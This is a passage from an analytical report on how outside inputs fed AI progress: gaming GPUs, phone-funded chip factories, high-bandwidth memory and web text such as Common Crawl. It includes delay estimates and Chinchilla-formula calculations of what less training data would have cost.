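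If each graphics card was as fast as 2.8 CPUs, a single CPU could have trained AlexNet in about a month. If each card was as fast as 40 CPUs, it would have taken over 14 months. Both estimates are this report's own calculations, using ratios measured on older cards. A month would have been tolerable for one run, but researchers need many trial runs to find a network that works.

### A thousand computers or three

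Google had meanwhile built a very large network without GPUs. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for three days. The network was so large that they split each copy across 169 machines. They ran five copies on different parts of the data, and central servers collected the corrections to the weights. Nobody had labelled the frames, yet one unit came to respond to human faces. As a face detector, it was right 81.7% of the time, while always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%.

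A Stanford group that included Andrew Ng, who had also worked on the Google experiment, then tried to do the same with gaming cards. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) describe training networks with a billion weights in a couple of days on three servers, each holding four GTX 680 cards. The best face detector in their 1.8-billion-weight network was right 88.2% of the time. With 16 servers, they could train a network with six times as many weights, 11.2 billion, in about three days, but its best face detector was less accurate, at 86.5%.

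The cards accounted for only part of the improvement. A card could compute corrections in milliseconds per image, but sending 250 million weights to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least 8 seconds. Coates and colleagues therefore used other technology from outside AI. They connected the servers with InfiniBand, a much faster kind of network common in supercomputers, and built on existing software for passing messages between machines and multiplying matrices.

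A rough calculation suggests that much of the saving came from wasting less of the hardware's capacity. Suppose each of Google's 16,000 cores had the same peak speed as those in the Intel chip that Lee and colleagues tested, about 25 billion operations a second. Together they could have done about 400 trillion a second. Coates and colleagues got about 1 trillion from each card with well-tuned code, or 12 trillion from all twelve. At peak speed, Google's cores could therefore have done more than 30 times as much arithmetic (own calculation). Programs seldom reach a chip's peak speed, but even at a third of it Google would have been far ahead.

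### How long AI would have waited without GPUs

Google's equipment cost around $1 million and the Stanford system around $20,000, according to The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear*, which credits Wired for the prices. It is unclear whether the $20,000 bought three servers or all sixteen, but three is more likely, because sixteen would work out at $1,250 each, which seems too cheap for a server with two processors and four graphics cards. The two systems did roughly comparable work, but Google's cost about 50 times as much.

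Closing a 50-fold gap takes log₂ 50 = 5.6 doublings. Epoch AI estimated that GPU price-performance doubles every 2.1 to 2.5 years. If CPUs had improved at that rate and budgets had stayed the same, researchers would have had to wait 12 to 14 years to buy the Stanford system's capability for $20,000. If budgets had instead risen enough for training compute to grow 4.4-fold a year, as it did in the decade or so after 2010, the delay would have been ln 50 / ln 4.4, or 2.6 years.

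The true figure could be below this range, because part of the 50-fold gap came from the faster network and better software, which a CPU cluster could also have had. The table repeats the calculation with two smaller gaps. Raina and colleagues found the 10-fold gap with locally connected networks, the same general type as Google's, and the 3.9-fold gap is Intel's figure for multiplying matrices. Both rows assume that a card and a CPU cost the same (own calculations).

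| Gap between GPU and substitute | Delay with fixed budgets | Delay if compute grows 4.4-fold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50-fold (press prices for whole systems) | 12 to 14 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold (locally connected networks) | 7 to 8 years | 1.6 years |
| 3.9-fold (tuned matrix multiplication) | 4 to 5 years | 11 months |

For a rich company, the delay could have been zero. Google got its result first, using CPUs, and the Stanford group then repeated it for less money. Faster progress in CPUs would also shorten the delay. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold a decade, and at that pace even the 50-fold gap would close in 6 to 8 years.

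Someone might also have built another suitable chip. In an essay on how hardware shapes research, Hooker (2020) estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. But earlier specialised chips for neural networks had failed because they had no consumer market. A replacement for the GPU would have needed millions of customers who wanted it for something else, or an investor who already believed in neural networks.

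For the same reason, the delay could have been longer than 14 years. The second column of delays assumes that budgets would have grown anyway, but they grew partly because cheap experiments had worked. Cireşan's group in Switzerland and Krizhevsky's in Toronto got their results with one or two gaming cards. Without those results, fewer companies might have bought million-dollar clusters. CPUs might also have improved more slowly. Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that power limits had begun to constrain the clock speed of single processors. If price-performance had doubled only every four years, a 50-fold gap would have taken 23 years to close.

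If the substitute is tuned CPUs on fast networks, a delay of one to eight years, as in the lower two rows of the table, seems easier to defend than one of 12 to 14 years. The range is still wide, mostly because it is unclear who would have paid.

### The hardware lottery

Money might also have gone to different ideas. Hooker uses "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs ran them slowly, and for two decades most of the field preferred other approaches. Then a chip designed for video games turned out to suit neural networks, which Hooker regards as a fluke.

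The argument combines a claim about timing with a claim about selection. The claim about timing is that a good idea had to wait for a chip, and the experiments above support it well. Cireşan and colleagues beat more sophisticated methods with an old one once they could run it 40 times faster. The claim about selection is that GPUs favoured ideas that fit them over others that might have been better. This is much harder to test, since nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done with thirty years of suitable hardware. Hooker concedes that the counterfactual is difficult to model. (Hooker also misreports the hardware that Coates and colleagues used, though the argument does not depend on it.)

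In early experiments, researchers changed their networks to suit the chip. Scherer and Behnke merged two kinds of layer because the graphics card had too little memory to keep them separate. Krizhevsky and colleagues split AlexNet across two cards, which exchanged data only at certain layers. Coates and colleagues began with a network whose connections were too irregular for fast matrix software and got disappointing speeds. They then grouped the units into blocks in which every unit took input from the same patch of the image, so each block could be computed as an ordinary matrix multiplication. They aimed for blocks of 96 units because of the design of Nvidia's chips.

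The best objection comes from biology. *GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) argues that the cortex and deep learning follow much the same strategy on very different hardware. Both use huge, relatively unstructured networks that learn by predicting their input. If evolution arrived at this strategy without GPUs, its success in AI is unlikely to be an accident of the games market. The essay attributes most of the differences between brains and artificial networks to hardware, though it notes that this overstates its author's view.

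This weakens the claim about selection but does not refute it. The two cases are not independent, because researchers borrowed from the brain. Le and colleagues modelled parts of their network on the visual cortex. Neuroscientists also still debate how the cortex learns. And the two cases are similar only in their general strategy, so another design that was equally brain-like but poorly suited to GPUs might have done better.

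Google's CPU experiment is further evidence that large neural networks would have attracted attention without GPUs. It seems that graphics chips strongly affected when neural networks succeeded and which versions researchers built, but that the general approach would probably have succeeded eventually without them. Later chips may have narrowed researchers' options further. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, describes modern chips as exceptionally good at the matrix multiplications that commercial neural networks need, which leaves other ideas at a disadvantage.

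The lottery is also another reason why a log share may credit algorithms with gains that depended on the chip.

### The three tests, up to 2013

The chip, CUDA and the programs for training networks on it give different answers to the three tests.

| Input | Who paid for most of it? | For what purpose? | Did a decision or rule consider its effect on AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaming GPUs | Game players and other buyers of graphics cards | Drawing images | No |
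| Brook and CUDA | Public funders, Stanford's other sponsors and Nvidia | General-purpose computing | No sign of one |
| Neural-network programs for GPUs | Mostly research funders and universities | AI research | Yes, in some funding decisions |

The gaming GPU is clearly an input to AI from outside the field, and governments did not regulate it in this period. They restricted exports of very fast computers because they were worried about weapons, but gaming cards were ordinary consumer products.

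CUDA also counts as an outside input, though a little less clearly. Nvidia wanted to sell chips for many kinds of calculation, and neural networks were a minor use when it released the software. Nvidia's interest in them had grown by 2013, when its employee Bryan Catanzaro co-authored the Stanford paper. Chips that Nvidia designed after then need a separate assessment.

The neural-network programs were AI-specific. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded Raina and colleagues through a programme on transfer learning, a branch of AI, and the US Navy's research office also funded them. DARPA obviously considered the effect on AI when it decided to fund such work, so these programs were not ungoverned in the sense used here, even though its aim was to speed AI up. The programs also cost little compared with the chips, since a few researchers could write them in months.

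## Separating general chip progress from chips designed for AI

AI played no part in the development of the gaming cards used in the early experiments. Nvidia's current data-centre chips are made mainly for AI, but they depend on factories and memory that other customers helped pay for. Estimates of the share of chip gains since 2012 that came from general progress range from 13% to more than half, mostly because they define general progress differently.

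### Where a thousandfold gain came from

The best-known breakdown comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares the top speeds of Nvidia's chips at inference, which means running a finished model. Speed rose from about 4 trillion operations a second on the K20X in 2012 to about 4,000 trillion on the H100 ten years later. A later version, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), adds the B200, at 20,000 trillion. The log shares here are this report's own calculations.

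| Source of gain | K20X to H100 (10 years) | Log share | K20X to B200 (12 years) | Log share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Process technology | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Chip area | none listed | 0% | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | 100% | 4,800× | 100% |

**Number formats.** The K20X did most of its arithmetic on 32-bit numbers because graphics needs that precision. Neural networks tolerate much coarser rounding, so Nvidia added 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit formats. Long multiplication involves multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to a quarter. According to Dally's 2023 slides, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier made with one older manufacturing process takes up 27 times the area of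 an 8-bit integer one and uses 18 times the energy. That fits well with the 16-fold gain from using 8-bit numbers. By the same rule, 4-bit numbers should bring the gain to 64-fold, but Dally lists 32-fold, and the B200 is indeed only twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

**Complex instructions.** Before a chip can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. On a GPU this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while one multiplication and one addition in 16-bit arithmetic take only 1.5. Nvidia therefore made each instruction do more work. As Dally explained in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), one instruction on the V100 of 2017 multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which requires 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Nvidia sells the circuits that carry out this instruction as tensor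 cores. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30. Energy per multiplication or addition falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14 (own calculation), which is close to Dally's figure of 12.5.

Process technology is the manufacturing method that sets how small and efficient a chip's transistors are. Dally estimates that it improved performance per watt 3-fold between the K20X and the B200. That is less than the sevenfold difference between the labels of the two processes, which are "28 nanometres" for the K20X and "4 nanometres" for the B200.

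**Sparsity.** Many weights in a trained network are close to zero and can be dropped with little loss of accuracy. If a developer sets two of every four weights to zero, Nvidia chips since the A100 of 2020 can skip them and double their nominal speed. The feature doesn't speed up networks that haven't been pruned in this pattern.

The B200 gets more chip area by joining two chips, each as large as the factory's machines can print, to work as one. Dally admitted in the talk that "we kind of cheated a little bit" by counting the pair as one GPU.

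### Is manufacturing's share really 13%?

Dally has an interest in crediting design, because design is what sets Nvidia apart. Nvidia pays other companies, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, to make its chips, and its competitors can buy the same manufacturing. That does not make the numbers wrong, but the 13% depends on Dally's choice to measure the total gain in speed and the manufacturing gain in performance per watt, which favours design.

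Speed has risen more than efficiency because the chips now use far more power. Nvidia (2017) gives a limit of 235 watts for the K40, a close relative of the K20X, and the H100 uses up to 700. Some of the thousandfold gain therefore came from tripling the power each chip uses, a factor the breakdown does not list. For the B200, the 2024 slides give a 5,000-fold gain in speed but only a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, which implies about four times the power.

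Manufacturing's share of the gain is larger if measured by transistor density. The K40, which uses a version of the K20X's chip, has 7.1 billion transistors on 551 square millimetres, or 12.9 million per square millimetre. The H100 has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, according to Nvidia (2022), or 98 million per square millimetre. Density therefore rose 7.6-fold, a log share of 29%. This is consistent with Dally's remark that wire spacing shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, because density rises with the square of that factor and 2.76² is about 7.6.

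We can also set aside the AI features and compare the chips on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which games and many scientific programs use. Nvidia's K20X datasheet (2013) lists 3.95 trillion operations a second, and the H100 reached 60 trillion at launch. The 15-fold gain came from 6.3 times as many arithmetic units, each running 2.4 times as fast. Better manufacturing, a larger chip, more power and general design work all contributed, and all would have helped users who did not use AI.

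Training needs a separate calculation because developers usually train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and without sparsity. The H100's 16-bit tensor-core speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second is 253 times the K20X's 32-bit speed. All the shares in this table are this report's own calculations for 2012 to 2022.

| Measure of general chip progress | Gain, K20X to H100 | Log share of the 1,000-fold inference gain | Log share of the 253-fold training gain |
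| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance per watt from process technology (Dally) | 2.5× | 13% | 17% |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 7.6× | 29% | 37% |
| Transistors per chip | 11.3× | 35% | 44% |
| Speed in 32-bit arithmetic | 15× | 39% | 49% |

Nvidia was able to triple the power, so the extra transistors did get used. Dally's measure would be right if power were the only limit on a chip, since extra transistors are no use if the chip cannot run them. I would put manufacturing's share of the training gain nearer to a third than to a sixth. If "general chip progress" also includes the design work and larger chips that benefit all users, about half is reasonable.

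Without better manufacturing, most of the AI features would have been impossible at this scale. At the K20X's transistor density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would cover about 6,200 square millimetres (own calculation). That is more than seven times the H100's actual area, which is already near the largest that lithography machines can print as a single chip. Credit is hard to divide between factors that multiply, such as manufacturing and AI-specific design, and log shares do not solve this problem.

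The share of the gain that came from general progress also fell over time. From the K20X to the P100 of 2016, the top speed on Dally's chart rose 5.4-fold and the 32-bit speed rose 2.7-fold, so general progress accounts for 59% of the gain. From the P100 to the H100, a period in which tensor cores were introduced, the top speed rose 189-fold and the 32-bit speed rose 5.7-fold, so general progress accounts for 33% (own calculations).

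These are all top speeds from specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach. The breakdown omits another AI-specific gain, which came from software. Dally's 2023 slides show that better software made the same A100 chips up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests within two and a half years.

### Price-performance of AI chips and other GPUs

How much computing a laboratory can afford depends on the price of chips as well as their speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years overall, and every 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used. The difference is not statistically significant, and it may only mean that laboratories had started buying better cards. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which used more chips, found similar doubling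 times of 2.5 years for GPUs in general and 2.1 years for AI chips.

The main figures in both studies understate how much design for AI mattered, because they are for 32-bit arithmetic and leave out the features that Nvidia added for AI. The 2023 study measured those features separately. On average, chips that support 16-bit tensor arithmetic do it about 8 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 does it 15 times as fast.

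Combining the general trend with the gains from low-precision tensor arithmetic gives another estimate of the split. Doubling every 2.5 years produces a 16-fold gain in ten years. If low-precision tensor arithmetic adds a factor of 8, the general trend accounts for 57% of the combined gain on a log scale, and if the added factor is 15, the share is 51% (own calculations). These shares roughly match the 49% from the comparison of the K20X and the H100, although the methods share some of their data. But the general trend might be slower. In Epoch AI's later hardware database, raw operations per second grow by only about 20% a year, or sixfold in a decade, before the gains from tensor cores and shorter numbers.

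More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the performance per dollar of AI chips, weighted by sales, rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Nearly all the improvement came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to the generation of chips that includes the B200. The measure multiplies each operation by the length in bits of the numbers used, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not count as a gain.

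Nvidia's profit margin also affects these figures. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 58.8% in the year to January 2017, according to NVIDIA's *2017 Annual Report* (2017). In the quarter to October 2026 it was 74.8%, as Nvidia reported that November. With the same costs and the old margin, prices would be about 39% lower and a dollar would buy 1.6 times as much computing (own calculation). Griliches's first kind of spillover depends on buyers paying less than a product's full value. AI developers probably still do, but Nvidia now keeps more of that value than when it sold mainly to gamers.

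### Factories that phone buyers paid for

For most of this period, chip manufacturing improved largely for purposes other than AI. A leading-edge chip factory costs well over ten billion dollars, and it needs customers who will buy huge numbers of chips as soon as it opens. In the 2010s those customers were mostly phone makers. Smartphones brought in about half of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and 2020, according to its annual reports.

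Phone chips also suit a new process because they are small. A speck of dust or a misprinted wire can ruin a chip, and a large chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, the fraction of chips without a defect is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. Suppose a new process starts with 0.5 defects per square centimetre and later improves to 0.1 (both figures are invented). The share of chips without a defect would rise from 61% to 90% for a phone chip of 1 square centimetre, and from 2% to 44% for a chip the size of the H100. Designers can rescue some flawed chips by switching off the bad parts, and Nvidia sells the H100 with only 132 of its 144 processing blocks in use. Even so, a manufacturer would much rather start a new process with phone chips.

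Phone buyers had been paying for TSMC's 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes for about two years before Nvidia's largest AI chips used them. Apple's phone chips moved to the 7-nanometre process in 2018 and to the 5-nanometre process in 2020. Nvidia's A100 used the 7-nanometre process in 2020, and its H100 used a refined version of the 5-nanometre process in 2022.

If AI chips had been one generation behind, the delay would have been modest. The H100 has 1.5 times the transistor density of the A100. A 1.5-fold loss of speed would mean a delay of 1.2 to 1.5 years with fixed budgets, or about three months if training compute grows 4.4-fold a year (own calculations). But a world without smartphones might have fallen several generations behind. The most likely substitute source of funding is the personal computer, which paid for Intel's factories when they led the industry. PC sales alone probably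 could not have funded the rising cost of each new process, since they stopped growing in the early 2010s.

Phone buyers no longer pay most of the cost of developing new chip manufacturing processes. In 2022 high-performance computing, which includes processors for PCs and servers as well as AI chips, overtook smartphones as TSMC's largest source of revenue. Nvidia also had TSMC customise the processes for the V100 and the H100, so they differed from the ones used for phone chips.

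### Memory from a gaming card

A chip's speed is wasted while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory reduces the wait by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside the processor, where the short distance allows thousands of connections. Nvidia's P100, which used high-bandwidth memory, had a 4,096-bit link to its memory, compared with 384 bits for the K40, which used conventional graphics memory.

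AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics, developed high-bandwidth memory with the memory maker SK Hynix and first sold it in 2015 on a gaming card, the Radeon R9 Fury X. Nvidia put the next version into the P100 a year later. Memory bandwidth rose from 288 gigabytes a second on Nvidia's K40 to 900 on the V100, about 3,000 on the H100 and 8,000 on the B200.

Dally's breakdown counts only arithmetic, so this memory has a log share of zero in it. Yet without the memory, much of the chip's arithmetic capacity would go unused. To stay busy, the K20X had to do about 16 operations for each byte it read. The H100 has to do about 330 in 16-bit training, and with the K40's memory it would have to do nearly 3,500 (own calculations). Training can reach 330 because large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times. Running a chatbot for a single user involves much less reuse, so slow memory would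 slow it down more.

Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that the memory bandwidth of AI chips doubled only about every four years, no faster than that of other GPUs. High-bandwidth memory seems to have kept AI chips' bandwidth higher than other GPUs' without making it grow faster.

High-bandwidth memory soon became mainly a data-centre technology. Most gaming cards kept or went back to cheaper memory, while data-centre chips adopted each new version. The H100, a data-centre chip, was the first GPU to use the third generation. Gamers and AMD paid for part of the early development, but data centres funded most of the later work.

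### When the payer changed

Nvidia's accounts show when AI replaced games as its main source of revenue. In the year to January 2017, gaming brought in $4.1 billion of its $6.9 billion in revenue. The data centre business was much smaller, but its share of quarterly revenue doubled from 7% to 14% within a year, according to the figures in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results*. The shares below are our own calculations from the company's annual results.

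| Nvidia's fiscal year (to late January) | Gaming | Data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 59% | 12% |
| 2022 | 46% | 39% |
| 2023 | 34% | 56% |
| 2024 | 17% | 78% |
| 2025 | 9% | 88% |
| 2026 | 7% | 90% |

Nvidia's data-centre revenue overtook its gaming revenue in fiscal 2023, which ran from early 2022 to January 2023. In the quarter to October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the company's $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%. Gaming accounted for at most 7%, but its exact share is no longer public because Nvidia now reports it together with workstations, cars and robotics, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026).

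These shares are only a rough guide to who paid for AI chips. "Data centres" includes scientific computing and networking equipment, and some buyers of gaming cards were mining cryptocurrency or training networks at home. Nvidia also has to pay for a chip's development before it can sell the chip, and according to Dally, designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. The H100 came out in 2022, so Nvidia's engineers designed it while gaming was still the company's largest business. Gamers therefore probably helped to finance the H100, even though only two of its 66 processing clusters can run graphics programs.

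By fiscal 2026, gaming could not have financed such work. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $18.5 billion on research and development that year, more than its $16.0 billion in gaming revenue.

### What AI demand now costs consumers

Gamers once made computing cheaper for AI researchers, and AI developers now compete with them for the same factories and memory. The competition is clearest in memory. The memory maker Micron estimates that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary computer memory, so manufacturers give up a lot of consumer memory when they move production to AI chips. Micron announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory directly to consumers. A few months later, TechSpot reported shortages and high memory prices across the industry.

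Graphics cards also need memory. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned in February 2026 that supply constraints would hold back gaming sales in the next quarter and beyond. Chief executive Jensen Huang expected supply to be "very tight" for a couple of quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report* (2026).

How much this added to the price of a graphics card is harder to establish. Nvidia's revenue outside data centres was about 40% higher in the quarter to October 2026 than a year earlier (own calculation). Nvidia may have sold more graphics cards, charged more for them, or sold more workstations and robotics chips. We would expect tight supply and rising revenue if prices had gone up, but the accounts do not separate price from quantity.

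Gamers have also benefited from chip technology developed for AI. Nvidia's gaming cards now use AI to improve the picture, using a type of circuit that the company first built for data centres.

### The three tests, before and after the change

| Input and period | Who paid for most of it? | For what purpose? | Did a decision or rule consider its effect on AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's GPUs up to 2016 | Mostly game players | Graphics and scientific computing | No sign of one |
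| Data-centre GPUs with tensor cores, 2017 to mid-2022 | Data-centre customers, probably with help from gaming profits | Mainly AI | No export rule aimed at AI chips yet |
| Data-centre GPUs since late 2022 | AI developers and cloud companies | AI | Yes, US export controls |
| Leading-edge factories up to about 2021 | Phone buyers more than any other group | Phones and other electronics | No sign of one |
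| Leading-edge factories since 2022 | Phone buyers and data-centre customers | Both | Yes, US controls on chipmaking equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory in 2015 | AMD, SK Hynix and buyers of gaming cards | Graphics | No sign of one |
| High-bandwidth memory in the 2020s | Data-centre customers | Mainly AI | Yes, US export controls since December 2024 |

Nvidia began designing its largest chips for AI while most of its revenue still came from gaming. The K20X's datasheet lists uses such as weather modelling, seismic processing and finance, and does not mention neural networks. Four years later, Nvidia called the V100's tensor cores "purpose-built for deep learning". The V100 is best classed as AI-specific because Nvidia built its most important feature for AI, although gaming revenue helped fund it.

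For about five years, these chips were AI-specific but still ungoverned in the sense used here. Since 2022, export rules have affected the chips' design as well as their sale. To stay within the limits, Nvidia made a weaker chip for China, the H20. By Epoch AI's figures, it gave buyers about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. In February 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the following quarter.

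## Tracing the web text, images and code used for training

AI developers have replaced game players as the main buyers of Nvidia's chips. The shift toward AI is less complete for training data. People still write most of the text for other people to read, but developers put more and more work into selecting, cleaning and rewriting it.

### Photographs and paid labels

ImageNet, the photograph collection on which Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, combined free material with paid work. A team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published it in 2009. The team took nouns from WordNet, a database of English words compiled at Princeton University, and used search engines to find photographs for each noun. It then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture showed the object. The collection grew to about 14 million images,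 and the annual ImageNet contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories.

The photographs were an outside input, since people had taken them for friends, customers or their own albums. The labels were AI-specific, because the team bought them to train and test image-recognition programs. AlexNet needed both, so the Shapley method gives each half the credit. Commissioning the photographs would have cost $14 million even at a dollar each (own calculation), which a university group could hardly have afforded.

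In its main training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. The text itself supplies the answer, so developers did not need to pay for labels and could use text in bulk, wherever they found it.

### Common Crawl, Reddit and Wikipedia

Much of that text came through Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that copies web pages and gives the copies away. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) traces it to Gil Elbaz, who left Google in 2007 worried that its store of web data would give it a "monopoly of innovation". He wanted researchers and small companies to have the same kind of data. Tax filings show that his foundation gave Common Crawl about $4 million between 2007 and 2022. For most of that time, Common Crawl's users were mainly researchers in various fields.

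Since 2017, Common Crawl has published a new crawl of three to five billion pages roughly every month. Its software ranks websites by how easily a reader could reach them by following links, and takes more pages from higher-ranked ones. It saves the text and page code but few images, and it never copies a whole site. Staff told Baack that the archive covers only a very small part of the web.

Baack collected 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023, mostly from two survey papers, and read the paper behind each to find out how many depended on Common Crawl. At least 30 of them, or 64%, were trained on a filtered version of it. The true share may be higher, since the developers of some models, including GPT-4, did not disclose their data. The count weights all models equally, regardless of how widely they were used, and does not measure how much of each model's text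 came from Common Crawl.

OpenAI built a dataset called WebText from pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains that a link needed a score of at least three from users' votes, which OpenAI took as a sign that people found the page interesting or useful. Reddit users did this sorting for free, while ImageNet's makers had paid for a similar kind of work.

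Reddit users' votes also influenced which Common Crawl pages developers kept. Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* gives the example of Pile-CC, a popular filtered version. Its makers trained a program to recognise pages similar to those that Reddit users had voted for, and discarded much of the rest. Baack objects that Reddit's users are a fairly uniform group, so their taste is a poor measure of quality.

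Volunteers wrote Wikipedia for encyclopedia readers, and donations paid for its servers. Programmers put code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, mainly so other programmers could use it.

### What the models trained on

A source's share of the available text can differ greatly from its share of training, because developers repeat some sources and use only part of others. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI had 499 billion tokens available and trained GPT-3 on 300 billion. Filtered Common Crawl made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of those used in training. Baack's statement that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl is therefore correct only for the available text.

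The table adds two newer models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training data for the Allen Institute for AI's fully open model of the same name. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the data mix for the other model. The shares of available text are this report's own calculations.

| Model | Source | Share of text available | Share of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Common Crawl | 82% | 60% |
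| | Pages linked from Reddit | 4% | 22% |
| | Books | 13% | 16% |
| | Wikipedia | 0.6% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | Common Crawl web pages | 87% | 76% |
| | Academic PDFs | 10% | 14% |
| | GitHub code | 1.5% | 7% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) | Code | 25% | 55% |
| | General web text | 28% | 15% |
| | Science and mathematics | 9% | 21% |
| | PDFs, books and journals | 11% | 8% |
| | Other languages | 28% | 2% |

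The two recent mixes differ so much that no single figure for the share of web text describes current models. Code makes up 7% of Olmo 3's training data and 55% of Microsoft's. The labels also overlap. Microsoft counts a web page about physics as science, so more than 15% of its training text came from the web.

Nearly all of Microsoft's 30 trillion training tokens seem to be an outside input by origin. The company left out text generated by language models and tried to remove it from the web pages it collected. It also bought some datasets from other firms and does not name them all.

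Training on code can help models with ordinary language. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that mixing Python programs into English training text could double the effective amount of data, even on tests that involved no programming.

### What a hundredth of the text would have cost

How much worse would GPT-3 have been if its developers had found only 3 billion tokens, about as much as its Wikipedia set, instead of 300 billion? Researchers at DeepMind published a formula in 2022 that gives a rough answer. It is known as the Chinchilla formula, after the model they trained to test it:

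*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, since nobody can predict every word. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite network and finite text.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. The new estimates were *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

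GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so its network term is 0.06. Cutting the training text from 300 billion tokens to 3 billion raises the text term from 0.13 to 0.71 and the loss from 2.01 to 2.59. The probability the model typically gives to the right token falls from about 13% to 7.5%.

We can also express the damage as a reduction in effective compute. With unlimited text and the best choice of network size, reaching a loss of 2.01 takes 1.9 × 10²³ operations, while reaching 2.59 takes only 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Having a hundredth of the text is therefore like having 1/2,500 of the compute. The table repeats the calculation with the original constants and with a third set from *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026). All the results are our own calculations.

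| Constants | Loss with 300 billion tokens | Loss with 3 billion tokens | Equivalent cut in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 1.98 | 2.58 | 1,500-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.01 | 2.59 | 2,500-fold |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 2.04 | 2.60 | 3,800-fold |

Using different constants changes the estimated loss only a little, but it changes the estimated compute more. A bigger problem is that the formula fits badly when a network has very little text for its size. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, some of which had a much higher loss than similar runs. GPT-3 with 3 billion tokens would have had 0.017 tokens per weight, so its actual loss would probably have been higher than 2.59.

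On the other hand, developers can use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion weights, and found that four passes over a text were nearly as good as four times as much new text. After that the benefit shrinks. In their formula, *U* tokens repeated *R* times after the first pass are worth this many new tokens:

*D*′ = *U* + 15*U* (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

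However many times a dataset of *U* tokens is repeated, it is worth at most 16*U* new tokens. For GPT-3, four passes over 3 billion tokens would be worth 11 billion new ones and would reduce the cut in compute from 2,500-fold to 220-fold. With unlimited repetition, the 3 billion tokens would be worth 48 billion, and the cut would be 17-fold (own calculations).

The 17-fold figure is too optimistic for such a large network. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained networks of different sizes on the same billion tokens. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a network with 127 million weights to four for one with 2 billion. In a second experiment, about a quarter of the runs that repeated data and that they could check did worse than a single pass over the same text, which the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues does not allow for. Microsoft AI made at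 most eight passes over any dataset.

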